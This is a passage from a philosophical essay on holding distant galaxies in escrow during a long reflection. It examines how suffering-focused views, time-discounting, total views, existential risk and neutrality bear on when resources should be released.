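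What happens after the release may matter more. People with a suffering-focused view and a 5% claim could leave their own galaxies empty, but the other 95% would go to claimants who may populate theirs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only one in ten billion would be unhappy, but the unhappy would still outnumber everyone alive today by about a quadrillion to one.

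The delay-loss formula fails in such cases because an immediate release may have negative expected value under the view. Suppose an immediate release scores −100, once the effects of everyone's shares are included, and a later, more careful release scores −50. The formula gives a delay loss of 50%, even though waiting halves the harm. Comparing the two scores directly works better for a suffering-focused view.

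If the wait never ended, someone else might settle the region. Tomasik supposes that human settlers would cause half as much suffering as aliens, in which case humans should go first if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% if there is an even chance that humans lose control of their settlement, and Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come. The Center for Reducing Suffering treats this kind of uncertainty as a reason not to conclude prematurely that human extinction would be better than settlement.

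Tomasik thinks suffering reducers would do better to accept settlement in return for stronger safeguards than to try to stop it, because people who want to expand will probably end up with most of the power. Tomasik also thinks waiting to learn more could plausibly bring enough overall benefit for those who gain to compensate suffering reducers, but suffering reducers could be sure of ending up no worse off only if they actually received concessions. One such concession would be a ban on simulations that contain suffering minds, agreed before any release and binding on every claimant.

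## Views that discount the future

A pure time preference reduces the weight of everyone's later well-being equally. If someone alive today survives to year 500 and has a neighbour born in year 470, it gives their well-being in year 500 the same small weight. A present-people view counts the survivor in full and the neighbour not at all.

### Time, risk and wealth

Most reasons for wanting benefits early have nothing to do with time itself. Broome (1994), in *Discounting the Future*, points out that economists usually discount commodities, the goods people buy and sell, whereas philosophers think about discounting well-being. It often makes sense to want a commodity early because its owner can use it to produce more later. A galaxy is a commodity in this sense, so someone may want one soon and still care equally about well-being at every date.

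Risk is another common reason for discounting the future. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit considers deaths from radiation that might escape in 400 years. At a discount rate of 5%, one death next year outweighs more than 200 million of those deaths. It is reasonable to worry less about the later deaths because doctors may have found a remedy by then, but only because this makes the deaths less likely. They would matter just as much if they happened. Parfit makes a similar point about wealth. If a benefit matters less when it goes to someone rich, the discount should depend on how rich people are rather than on when they live, since some people in the future may be poor.

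One way to separate these motives is to ask whether a claimant would still want an early release if the later one were certain to arrive and would do just as much good. A claimant who discounts only for risk would say no, and a more reliable trustee would resolve the complaint. A claimant who expects later people to be too rich to gain much would also say no. Only someone with a pure time preference would say yes. Pure time preference is a moral view with a claim of its own, whereas the other motives depend on predictions that people with any moral view might make.

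A discount rate can reflect either a preference for the present or an allowance for risk. *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿* (Mogensen, 2019) describes both in the debate over climate policy, where 𝛿 is the economists' symbol for pure time preference. William Nordhaus set it at 1.5% a year. Nicholas Stern thought any pure time preference indefensible and used 0.1% only to allow for the risk of human extinction. Someone who shares Stern's view would have no moral objection to holding resources in a safe escrow for a thousand years.

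### The case against discounting well-being

Most moral philosophers think the pure rate of time preference should be zero. In *Caring about the Distant Future*, the economist Cowen repeats an example from his earlier work with Parfit. You learn at 21 that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a constant rate of 1% a year, Cleopatra's generation could have given each person alive now less than one 700-millionth of the weight they gave one of their own.

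Cowen argues that impatience doesn't justify discounting the future. Someone who wants dinner now has to sit through the wait for it, but people who don't yet exist aren't waiting for anything. He adds that medieval peasants didn't gain anything from being born before us. Parfit compares distance in time with distance in space. Most people's closest relatives live near them, but nobody concludes that harm to people farther away matters less "at a rate of n percent per yard".

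These are strong objections to the idea that well-being is worth less in itself because it comes later, but defenders of discounting mostly don't claim that. Mogensen gives the example of caring more about one's wife than about anyone else, without thinking that other people have a lower moral status. If people may favour those they have a special relationship with, perhaps a generation may favour those who come soon after it.

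### Partiality between generations

Mogensen calls his account discounting for kinship. He treats the next generation as our children and the one after that as our grandchildren, and holds that our reasons for partiality weaken as the relationship becomes more distant. An obvious difficulty is that most people in the next generation are not my children. Mogensen answers with a case in which three people are drowning: Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter, and a stranger to both women. Hiroko and Nadezhda can save exactly two of them if they work together. Neither woman has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save the two children. In the same way, everyone alive today might together have reason to favour the next generation over later ones.

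Mogensen leaves open what kind of group "the world community now" is, and whether its reasons give individuals any duties. The argument seems to suit a decision about all the resources better than a decision about one share. Future people will all be descendants of humanity as a whole, but not all of them will be related to the adherents of a view with a 5% claim. Those adherents can appeal to kinship on behalf of their own descendants, but kinship gives them no reason to prefer strangers in year 50 to strangers in year 500.

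Parfit accepts that people may favour near relations, but denies that this makes it less wrong to inflict grave harm on others. He argues that a government that expects its nuclear tests to kill people shouldn't move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners die instead. Mogensen replies that relationships do matter to the ethics of harm, since most people think it much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto one's own child than onto a stranger. Few escrow decisions depend on this disagreement, because holding resources back is usually failing to help rather than inflicting harm. The disagreement would matter if people who received an early tranche wanted to use it in a way that endangered later generations.

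Morality can allow more partiality than it requires. For example, a parent may buy their child an expensive present when the money could have helped children in extreme poverty, but they don't have to. Mogensen thinks that people must favour closer relations to some extent, and may favour them much more than that. If so, a long escrow mostly stops these claimants from doing what they are permitted but not obliged to do, and only to a lesser extent from doing their duty.

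### Closeness in time itself

Lloyd defends the stronger view that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. Lloyd imagines someone trapped in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in 70 years. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought the right choice was to save the 5,000.

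Survey evidence is mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick that Lloyd discusses, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years were equally bad. Yet the median respondent considered saving 100 lives this year equivalent to saving 324 in a hundred years, which implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2%. Lloyd can explain both answers, because two deaths may be equally bad even though the duty to prevent one is stronger. But a single survey is weak evidence, and some respondents may have doubted that the later lives would really be saved.

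To explain why nearness should matter, Lloyd appeals to what each person can still affect. Nobody can change the past or send help faster than light, so everyone has a limited region of space and time in which they could have duties. The person in the bunker shares almost all of that region with people living five days later. She shares less of it with people living 70 years later, because 70 years of events that she could have influenced will be in their past. Lloyd suggests that sharing a moral burden in this way creates a special obligation, much as friendship does.

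This is also an answer to Parfit's comparison with space. If two people in different places need saving at the same moment, and the rescuer could reach either, the rescuer's region overlaps equally with both of theirs. Distance in space therefore makes no difference to the duty to save.

Lloyd's explanation is weakest in its assumption that a shared region creates any obligation at all. In *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, Beard and Kaczmarek observe that people alive now might have owned slaves, and would then have owed their former slaves reparations. Future generations could never share that duty. It would be absurd, they argue, if merely sharing this possible duty strengthened present people's obligations to one another. The objection seems right, but it weakens Lloyd's explanation more than the judgement about the bunker, which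 many people would make without any explanation for it.

Lloyd's explanation also implies that the duty to help a suffering animal is as strong in year 1,000 as it is today. A creature that cannot have moral duties has no region in which it might have them, so its distance in time cannot reduce the overlap. Adherents who planned to spend their whole share on animals would lose nothing by waiting, provided there were still animals to help.

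Cowen raises a problem for discounting that space settlement would make practical. An astronaut who travels at nearly the speed of light might return millions of years later, having barely aged. Cowen asks whether discounting would justify giving her ship too little fuel to land safely. Lloyd leaves such objections from relativity to later work. A view based on kinship gives a better answer, because the astronaut's family relationships are the same when she returns.

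### Fair access to help

Beard and Kaczmarek start from the fact that help can only go forwards in time. They compare this to a mining disaster in which a tunnel lets people pass from shaft A to shaft B but not back. Rescuers in A can help the injured in either shaft, while rescuers in B can help only those in B. If all the rescuers treat the injured alike, those in B receive more help in total. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that rescuers in A should give priority to the injured in A. Present people are in the same position as the injured in A, because later generations cannot help them.

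Fairness applies to burdens as well as benefits. In another of their cases, a miner climbing out of a shaft passes many trapped colleagues. She could rescue them more easily than anyone on the surface, but it would be unfair to leave the whole job to her. Similarly, present people can often help later people easily by investing early, and could end up doing far more than their share. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest asking present people for a sacrifice only if its benefits grow faster than the long-term interest rate.

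The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, without a time preference, the present generation might have to save at least two-thirds of its income. Parfit responds to this worry by limiting how much a generation must sacrifice, without giving later well-being less weight. If preventing a small disaster soon required the same sacrifice as preventing a large one later, a limit on sacrifice would give no reason to choose the small one, but a discount rate might. Beard and Kaczmarek think such a choice is very unlikely to arise, because later generations will usually have their own chance to prevent the later disaster.

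This argument has some force against an escrow, but it relies on later generations having plenty of resources of their own, and the supply of stars is limited. If present people use up a star, later people can't replace it by helping one another. Fair access therefore supports giving present people a reasonable share early much more than it supports a weight that keeps falling for thousands of years. The same is true of Parfit's limit on sacrifice, because a modest early release might satisfy it completely.

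### Constant rates and rates that level off

Lloyd and Parfit think any discount for closeness must level off, because special obligations come on top of a general duty to help anyone, and that duty doesn't fade with time. Mogensen estimates the lowest acceptable weight by looking at how we treat living strangers. A rate of 1.5% a year for 500 years reduces the weight on a descendant to 1/1,710. We shouldn't value our descendants less than living strangers, so this would be acceptable only if one of us counted for more than 1,710 strangers today. Mogensen finds that excessive and suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500. At a constant 1% rate, it would do so in about 625 years.

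For illustration, take the weight

w(t) = 0.1 + 0.9e^(−0.01t)

The 0.1 is the weight the holder thinks people owe to anyone at any date, and the 0.9 is the extra weight for closeness, which fades by about 1% a year. The table compares this view with one that discounts at a constant rate and one with a similar curve that levels off at 1/500. All three views are linear, and the ten tranches follow the same slow schedule as before, ending in year ten billion.

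| Weight on later well-being | Worth kept under ten tranches | Single release in year 1,000 | Single release in year 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1% a year without limit | 13.7% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Levels off at 1/500 | 13.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Levels off at 1/10 | 22.3% | 10% | 10% |

If the discount weight has a lower limit of a tenth, the last seven tranches provide nearly a third of the value retained under this view, whereas at a constant discount rate they provide practically none. The weight is already down to 0.11 by year 450, so extending an escrow from a thousand years to a million loses almost no more value. A limit of 1/500 is too low to have much effect on the ten-tranche schedule, and Lloyd thinks the true limit for the duty to save could well be even lower.

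Uncertainty about the right rate can produce the same curve. Suppose a holder is 90% confident that the right rate is about 1% and 10% confident that it is zero. Averaging the two weights by confidence gives 0.1 + 0.9e^(−0.01t). Cowen describes a similar method, due to the economist Martin Weitzman, in which the lowest plausible rate dominates calculations about the far future. Cowen objects that the weight still falls towards zero if every plausible rate is positive. It levels off only if the holder gives some credence to a rate of zero. Averaging across moral theories is also open to dispute.

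### Plans that later holders would reverse

A weight that levels off leads people to change their minds predictably. Suppose the trustee offers one galaxy in year 1,000 or two in year 1,100. Under the illustrative weight with a limit of a tenth, holders today see almost no difference between those dates, so they choose two. Holders in year 1,000 would give the immediate galaxy a weight of 1 and each later galaxy 0.43, for a total of 0.86, so they would choose the immediate one. At a constant 1% rate, holders today and holders in year 1,000 would both choose the single galaxy.

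Broome objects that policymaking "is not consistent with rational agency" when earlier and later judgements foreseeably conflict. Mogensen replies that only a suitably unified agent can be inconsistent. If I believe something and you deny it, neither of us is being inconsistent. A society in year 1,000 would consist of entirely different people, with their own children to care about, and there is no reason they should rank the options as we do.

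Lloyd argues that even a single, morally perfect person might have duties that change in this way. For example, a benefactor married to an archaeologist might learn that she will die and that he will later marry a cancer researcher. He would have a reason now to write a charter that commits his foundation to her museum forever, although he would later have a reason to fund cancer research. Lloyd thinks the best course might be to reserve only part of the money for the museum.

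### Present holders and later holders

Earlier and later judgements conflict, which raises the question of whose should prevail. Lloyd measures distance in time from the moment of choice, and on Mogensen's account each generation is closest to its own children. At a constant discount rate of 1% a year, present holders would give a release in year 1,000 about 0.005% of full weight. Holders in year 500 would give it 0.7%, those in year 900 would give it 37%, and those in year 1,000 would give it full weight.

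A view could instead discount from a fixed date, so that its holders in every century agree that well-being in our time matters most. That would avoid Broome's objection, and later holders would agree that the delay had destroyed nearly all of the share's value. But they would also have to believe that their own children matter about 1/20,000 as much as ours, and it is hard to imagine anyone believing that.

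If the claim belongs to present holders, the single release leaves them with almost nothing, and later payments don't change that. A parent who couldn't pay for a sick child's treatment is not compensated when a different parent, a thousand years later, can pay for theirs. Even if both parents believe that people should put their own children first, the later treatment helps a different child. A scheme based on this reading has to release some resources while today's holders can still use them.

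However, every later generation could make the same complaint. Holders in year 500 would want the resources then, and a trustee who always gave in would never hold anything back. Present holders would also gladly sell their late tranches for a tiny payment today, which is one way patient owners could come to hold most of the wealth.

Alternatively, the claim might belong to a succession of holders, much as a church can own an endowment for centuries while its members come and go. Each tranche would then get full weight from whoever holds the claim when it arrives, so the delay loss would be zero. The trustee would mainly have to preserve the claim, settle who counts as a holder in year 1,000, and stop today's holders from signing away what belongs to their successors.

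But this reading makes the delay loss zero for every schedule, even one with a ten-billion-year wait, so a strong preference for the near future would not affect how the scheme treats people who hold it. It also leaves out the holders who would receive nothing. Over a thousand-year escrow, about 40 generations of them would die before one generation received the whole share. If the view died out before then, nobody would be left to give the release full weight.

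Mogensen's answer to Broome makes it harder to treat successive holders of a view as one party. If people a thousand years apart are too separate for their preferences to be inconsistent with each other, they are probably also too separate for giving resources to one to make up for another's loss. For views based on kinship or closeness, the loss to present holders therefore seems real. That gives them a good case for receiving part of the share early, but not for taking all of it, since later holders would have equally strong reasons to care about the people close to them.

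Life extension would complicate this, because the same person might hold the view at both dates. At a constant 1% rate, she would sell the resources due to be released to her in year 1,000 for a ten-thousandth as much today, and she might well regret it when the year came. Mogensen allows that reason may require a single person to be consistent over time, even if it doesn't require this of a society. A trustee who blocked the sale would be protecting her from her own choice, which is harder to justify than protecting a holder who won't be born for another 900 years.

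## Views that want happy lives created early

On a total view, a future with more well-being is better, regardless of when that well-being occurs. Delay is bad on this view only if it causes fewer people ever to live happy lives.

Some people would object to a late start even if every missing life came later, because they think it bad in itself for the universe to stay nearly empty for another thousand years. This is a preference about timing, like a pure time preference. People with a total view may want an early release just as much, but only because they expect something to go wrong in the meantime. The resources may perish unused, a catastrophe may strike before the release date, or the trustee may never release anything.

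### Stars that burn for nobody

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimates how many potential lives are lost while the stars go unused. His low estimate is that the Virgo Supercluster could support 10²³ biological humans, in which case every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. His higher estimate assumes that minds can run on computers. One star could power about 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs roughly 10¹⁷ at most, so ten trillion stars could run about 10³⁸ minds. If each life lasts a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Bostrom also mentions the astronomer Milan Ćirković's estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but sets it aside because it assumes that people could use all the lost entropy.

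On the computer estimate, a thousand-year escrow forgoes 10³⁹ lives in this one supercluster. A linear view judges that loss as a proportion of all the lives the stars could support, so its absolute size is not a decisive objection to an escrow. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, they can support 10⁴⁵ lives in all, and the escrow forgoes a millionth of them.

Galaxies also move out of reach, and Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains the figure of one part in five billion a year. Light sent from Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years, and that radius shrinks by about one light-year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion. About three galaxies become permanently unreachable each year.

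| Length of wait | Galaxies that move out of reach | Usable time that passes, if the stars stay usable for a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 10% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 100% |

The galaxy losses for a million years and more come from Ord, and the first row applies the same yearly rate. The last column is an illustration. Ord finds that the proportions hardly change for ship speeds from 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

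Under the slow ten-tranche schedule, which ends in year ten billion, a patient linear view would lose about 10% of its share, because about 80% of the galaxies in the last tranche and 20% of those in the one before would be gone by their release dates. If the last tranche came in year 8,000 instead, the loss would be less than one part in a million.

The last column of the table may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that people can never make up for lost starlight. A star radiates less than 0.1% of its mass as light over its whole life, while matter falling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass. Ord points out that if settlers could use that process or something like it, the light that escaped before they arrived would be an insignificant part of the energy available. They could then support just as many lives later.

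Bostrom himself concludes that safety matters far more than speed. He argues that someone with a total view should try to maximise the chance that settlement eventually happens, and that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. A thousand-year escrow is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and a million-year escrow if it lowers the risk by a tenth of a point. Bostrom uses "astronomical waste" for the value lost through delay, though later writers often use it for what extinction would destroy, which is the larger loss by this reasoning.

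Better decisions can also make up for a delay. In *The Precipice*, Ord rejects a "grand strategy of haste" because the yearly loss is so small relative to what remains. By the calculation in *The Edges of Our Universe*, waiting a year is worthwhile if it improves what people do in each galaxy by one part in five billion. A thousand years of reflection would need to improve it by one part in five million, which is very likely achievable.

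All these figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration of cosmic expansion, keeps a constant density. That assumption looks less secure than it did when Ord wrote. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey don't quite fit the standard theory. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, describes evidence from another large survey that expansion doesn't match theoretical predictions, with a remote possibility that it will eventually reverse. *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) argues that the evidence that expansion has already stopped accelerating is fragile because it lacks measurements of nearby galaxies. The paper accepts that this gap doesn't explain away the evidence that dark energy changes over time.

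If dark energy weakened enough, there would be no limit on how many galaxies ships could eventually reach, and we would lose even less by waiting. If it grew stronger, expansion could one day tear galaxies apart, so long-term plans would have a deadline. Either change could matter a great deal to a schedule that runs for ten billion years, but a thousand-year escrow would still lose almost nothing.

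### Catastrophe before the release

A constant yearly risk of catastrophe works like a discount rate, just as a constant death rate does for a view that counts only present people. If the yearly risk is h, the chance that civilisation survives to year t is (1 − h)ᵗ. At a risk of 20% a century, or about 0.22% a year, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving until resources are released in year 1,000. Under a patient view, a share therefore keeps 11% of its value, the same as under a view that discounts at 0.22% a year in a world without this risk.

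The 20% comes from *High risk, low reward*, in which the philosopher David Thorstad uses it to represent pessimism about existential risk. Thorstad begins with a model in which every century that humanity survives has the same value and the risk never changes. In this model, the expected future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, but nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Even at the lower risk, a million-year escrow would lose more than 99.99% of its expected value, though a thousand-year escrow would lose only 1%.

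Many people who worry about catastrophe expect the danger to pass. The time of perils hypothesis, as Thorstad calls it, holds that risk stays high for several centuries while people learn to manage new technologies, then drops to a low level if they survive. If the risk were, say, 20% in each of the next three centuries and 0.01% in each century after that, a thousand-year escrow would lose only about 0.1% of the share's expected worth, as long as the escrow itself didn't alter the risk. Humanity would still have almost an even chance of dying out before the release, but it would have the same chance without the escrow. If it survived, nearly all of the long, safe future would still be to come.

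Bostrom's exchange rate between safety and speed also depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will later fall. Thorstad argues that this hypothesis isn't well supported. In his model with a constant 20% risk per century, taking one percentage point off this century's risk is worth about five and a half years of delay, compared with Bostrom's ten million. If risk does stay that high, a total view has a much stronger reason to hurry, but the future is also worth much less. Almost certainly nobody would survive the 2.5 million years it takes to reach Andromeda, so the galaxies would be worth very little to anyone, whenever the trustee released them.

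The risk seems unlikely to stay that high once people have spread out, however. Ord compares a civilisation with many independent settlements to a species, which usually outlives any of its members. Settlement might therefore end the time of perils, in which case an escrow that kept everyone on Earth would prolong it. If the risk were 20% a century, a thousand extra years of confinement would mean an 89% chance of extinction. A few self-sufficient colonies in the solar system could provide some of the same protection without anyone dividing up the galaxies, though they might be too close together to escape a war.

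Advocates of the long reflection want humanity to make itself safe first, which is the right order on a total view. But a longer wait requires a higher standard of safety. To keep the expected loss from a million-year wait below 1%, the risk of catastrophe must stay below about one in a million per century. Nobody has shown how to achieve or verify such a low risk.

### An escrow that never opens

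If there is a 1% chance that the escrow never opens, a total view loses 1% of its share in expectation, which is as much as it would lose to cosmic expansion over 50 million years of waiting. Someone who holds this view should therefore worry much more about the escrow never opening than about a long delay.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection might well become permanent. He argues that people's many small choices tend to go in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such change for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one needed only to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People who lived under it would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the debate required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

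Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, doubts that humanity could even reach a long reflection. Removing the risk of catastrophe would itself involve the kind of momentous and irreversible decisions that the reflection is supposed to precede. Stocker also expects that only authoritarian institutions could restrain all the people who would gain by acting sooner. He asks why people who could keep up a shared philosophical project for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

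These objections are strongest against a period of reflection that freezes all of society. An escrow over distant galaxies would restrict much less. People could keep changing their laws, technology and ways of life, and could use most of the solar system, as long as nobody sent ships to take what the trustee was holding. Ord's version is also milder than the one Hanson attacks, since it requires confidence only before each bold and potentially irreversible step. Still, a single successful launch could start a settlement that nobody could call back, so someone would have to watch every launch site for a thousand years. That is narrower than preventing all irreversible change, but it seems to require some authority that nobody can escape.

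Hanson's point about vetoes is another reason to prefer a fixed release date. A minority can keep the escrow shut if it opens only when people agree that they have reflected enough, but not if it opens in year 1,000 unless a large majority votes for an extension. Still, no rule can entirely bind the people of year 1,000. They may have grown up thinking of the untouched galaxies as a kind of nature reserve, and a majority might vote to keep them that way.

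Waiting may still be worth the risk that the escrow never opens. If that risk is 5%, waiting is justified on a total view if reflection makes the eventual use of the resources more than about 5.3% better. That improvement is easy to achieve if present values contain a mistake as serious as the acceptance of slavery, but hard to achieve if people would have corrected their mistakes just as quickly while settling the stars.

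### The owner who always has a reason to wait

A trustee who intends to open the escrow may never do so. *The philanthropist's paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a donor who thinks happiness is worth as much tomorrow as today. The donor sets up a trust and tells its executors to keep investing until the money can do as much good as possible. But because the money keeps growing, it can always do more good later, so the executors never spend it and it does no good.

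Economists have known a version of this puzzle for decades. Tjalling Koopmans called it the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. In a simple model of production, he found that zero is the smallest discount rate for which a best plan exists, so there is no best plan if later well-being counts for even slightly more than present well-being. *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* records a discussion in which one participant said Koopmans seemed surprised and even afraid to find that an open-ended future limits the preferences people can have.

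This is a problem for a total view in particular. Koopmans added up average well-being at each date, whereas a total view multiplies that average by the number of people. If the population grew forever at a steady rate, each generation's average well-being would carry more weight than the previous generation's, as if the discount rate were negative.

A finite universe avoids this problem, because nothing in it can grow forever. Waiting another year makes sense only if the gain is larger than the loss. Suppose the first year of reflection makes the resources 0.1% more valuable, and this yearly gain halves every century. If cosmic expansion is the only source of loss, the gain falls below the loss after about 2,200 years. An added one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year shortens this to about a thousand years. The gains might fade much more slowly, but as long as they fade, even a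 perfectly patient owner eventually has a reason to stop waiting.

In *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, Rendall also replies to the related claim that each generation should invest nearly all its income for the benefit of later ones. Rendall doubts that material investment keeps yielding benefits for so long, since it isn't obvious that people today would be much better off if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more. Rendall also argues that a moral rule must be one that every generation in a similar position could follow. If it were right for us to give up nearly everything for our successors, it would be right for them too, and everyone would be poor forever, which no plausible theory could require. Rendall accepts that great sacrifices for small benefits to rich future people might in principle be for the best, but thinks that in practice we do the most good over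 the long term by making sure that each generation lives decently.

The argument about rules also applies to an escrow. A trustee who asks each year whether one more year would help may always answer yes. But a trustee who chooses a rule for all current and future trustees can see that "always wait" gives nobody anything, and will prefer almost any finite date.

### Waiting for a colder universe

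Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilisations might sleep through the present era, or "aestivate", because it is too warm for efficient computing. They offer this as a possible explanation for why nobody has seen any aliens, but if happy minds can run on computers, their argument implies that a total view could gain enormously from delay, and that the gain would keep growing for over a trillion years.

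The argument relies on Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information uses at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a physical constant. Computers can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, but they still have to erase bits when they correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees. The same energy would then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. At that point, Sandberg and colleagues calculate, the mass of the Earth alone could power more computation than the entire observable universe could today. The floor also solves the puzzle of endless postponement, since there is nothing to gain by waiting once the temperature stops falling.

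The computing would be very slow. At the lowest temperatures, a system the size of a supercluster would need about 100 quadrillion years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Minds running at the computer's speed wouldn't notice the slowness, and on a total view it wouldn't matter. Ord is more cautious about the size of the gain, because hardware that works reliably in such cold may be impossible to build.

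Even if the whole gain is real, it supports expanding and collecting raw materials before sleeping, rather than leaving the galaxies alone. If the aestivators waited before collecting anything, the expansion of the universe would leave them with only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group after about 150 billion years. Aestivators would also have to keep their risk of extinction below about one in 200 million per century. At a higher constant risk, the chance of dying out in 1.4 trillion years would cancel even a 10³⁰-fold gain. Sandberg and colleagues say that the plan is rational only for a civilisation that has already dealt with urgent threats to its survival.

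Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the gain doesn't exist in a universe like the present one. Erasing a bit moves its disorder somewhere else, and any object that isn't yet as disordered as it could be can take it. They say that Sandberg and colleagues assume it has to go into the background radiation. An engine that runs on the heat flowing between two bodies at different temperatures, for example, can power the erasures and push the disorder into the colder body until the temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far from equilibrium the two bodies started, not on the temperature of empty space, so a computer can do this work now without giving up anything later.

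On this account, waiting for the universe to cool helps only after a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every such difference within it. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model is crude and omits features of an expanding universe that might undermine both sides' conclusions. But their main objection depends only on the universe being full of hot stars and cold planets, and it looks sound. On a total view, it removes the case for a trillion-year escrow. It also gives the trustee of a shorter escrow a reason to act during the wait, because stars and other uncontrolled matter keep losing their capacity for useful work.

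## When a loss from waiting counts as unfair

During a thousand-year escrow, a patient total view loses only about one part in five million of its share, as galaxies drift out of reach, while a linear view that counts only people alive today loses its entire share. But a big loss isn't automatically unfair. For example, a school that starts at eight is harder on late risers than on early ones, yet few people would say that the schedule is unfair to them.

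People with time-sensitive views could put their complaint like this:

1. A scheme meant to keep moral questions open should not favour one answer to them.
2. Deferral costs time-sensitive views more than it costs patient ones.
3. So deferral is not neutral, and the scheme breaks its own rule.

The figures for delay loss show that the second premise holds for any long escrow with a single release date. The argument therefore depends on whether the first premise is true and on what counts as favouring an answer.

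### Neutral aims and neutral effects

Political philosophers have long argued over whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes three kinds of neutrality. Neutrality of intentions requires that the state not adopt a policy to promote one way of life or because officials judge it better. Neutrality of effects concerns a policy's results, compared with some baseline. Neutrality of treatment, which Patten favours, requires the policy itself to give rival ways of life equal help or hindrance.

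A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. Patten imagines legislators who don't know whether a church's teachings are true but establish it so that the state gains authority from the majority religion. Many people would say this policy is clearly not neutral, even though the legislators' intentions are.

A trustee who chooses year 1,000 only because moral arguments may take that long isn't trying to favor any view. The usual justification for waiting, that so few galaxies are lost each year, does favor patient views, because the loss is small only by their standards. If only people alive today count, the yearly loss is closer to the proportion of them who die, about 0.8%, which is some 40 million times the proportion of galaxies lost. A better justification is that irreversible mistakes with the galaxies would be bad on most views, although even that matters little on a strict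 present-people view.

It is harder to say whether an escrow treats views equally. Giving every claimant the promised percentage on the same day can still suit some views worse than others, just as a canteen that serves everyone the same pork pie accommodates Muslims and vegetarians less well than other diners. A single release date has this fault if the trustee could have offered several dates without disrupting the reflection.

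Patten treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can override. How easily they override it depends partly on how badly a policy damages people's fair opportunity to live by their own convictions, and on whether a less burdensome policy would achieve the same purpose. The first premise is therefore too strong. A scheme for keeping moral questions open may burden some views more than others if nothing milder would work. The complaint still applies to any part of the wait that imposes heavy losses and does little for reflection. Holding back nearby resources that could keep people alive probably fails this test, but holding back Andromeda doesn't, because nobody could use it this century.

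Some groups that lose out from waiting have no valid complaint. Patten sees no reason to be neutral towards people whose ideas are hostile to everyone else's opportunity to live as they choose, so a group that meant to enslave its settlers couldn't call a late release of resources unfair.

### Whether wanting resources early is an expensive taste

The legal philosopher Dworkin (1981) gives a standard reply to people who get less out of an equal share in *What Is Equality?*. A wealthy man is drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, and a third is a poet who needs very little. To make them equally well off, he must leave the playboy extra money, because satisfying a taste for champagne costs more than satisfying a taste for beer. Most people would object to giving the playboy more but would accept a larger legacy for the blind child.

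A view that discounts the future at 1% a year looks rather like a taste for champagne. People who hold it receive as many galaxies as anyone else with an equal claim, but get less out of them because of what they believe. If the trustee gave them extra galaxies to compensate, other people would get fewer because of the discounters' beliefs.

However, the playboy wants more money than the poet, while people with time-sensitive views may want only the same amount sooner, which needn't reduce anyone else's share. Some of them also lose because they will be dead by the time the resources are allocated, which has little to do with taste. A patient who dies of a curable disease in year 30 of an escrow is more like the blind child than the playboy. Dworkin thinks people can reasonably regret not living a normal lifespan, but not failing to live as long as Methuselah. By that test, the patient has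 a good complaint, and a healthy person who wanted galaxies to live an extra thousand years has a weak one. If life extension made a thousand years normal, the healthy person's complaint would be good too.

Most views about distant galaxies aren't about their holders' own lives. Dworkin discusses such wishes using the example of Charles, who cares more about the survival of species than about almost anything else. The government builds a useful dam that wipes out the snail darter, a small fish. Charles would be as satisfied as his neighbours only if he received a vast sum of public money, which he could spend on lobbying. Dworkin denies that equality requires paying him this sum. Charles should have an equal vote and an equal chance to argue his case. If the same conflict keeps coming up, perhaps the community should also treat its decisions as a series and defer to him at least once.

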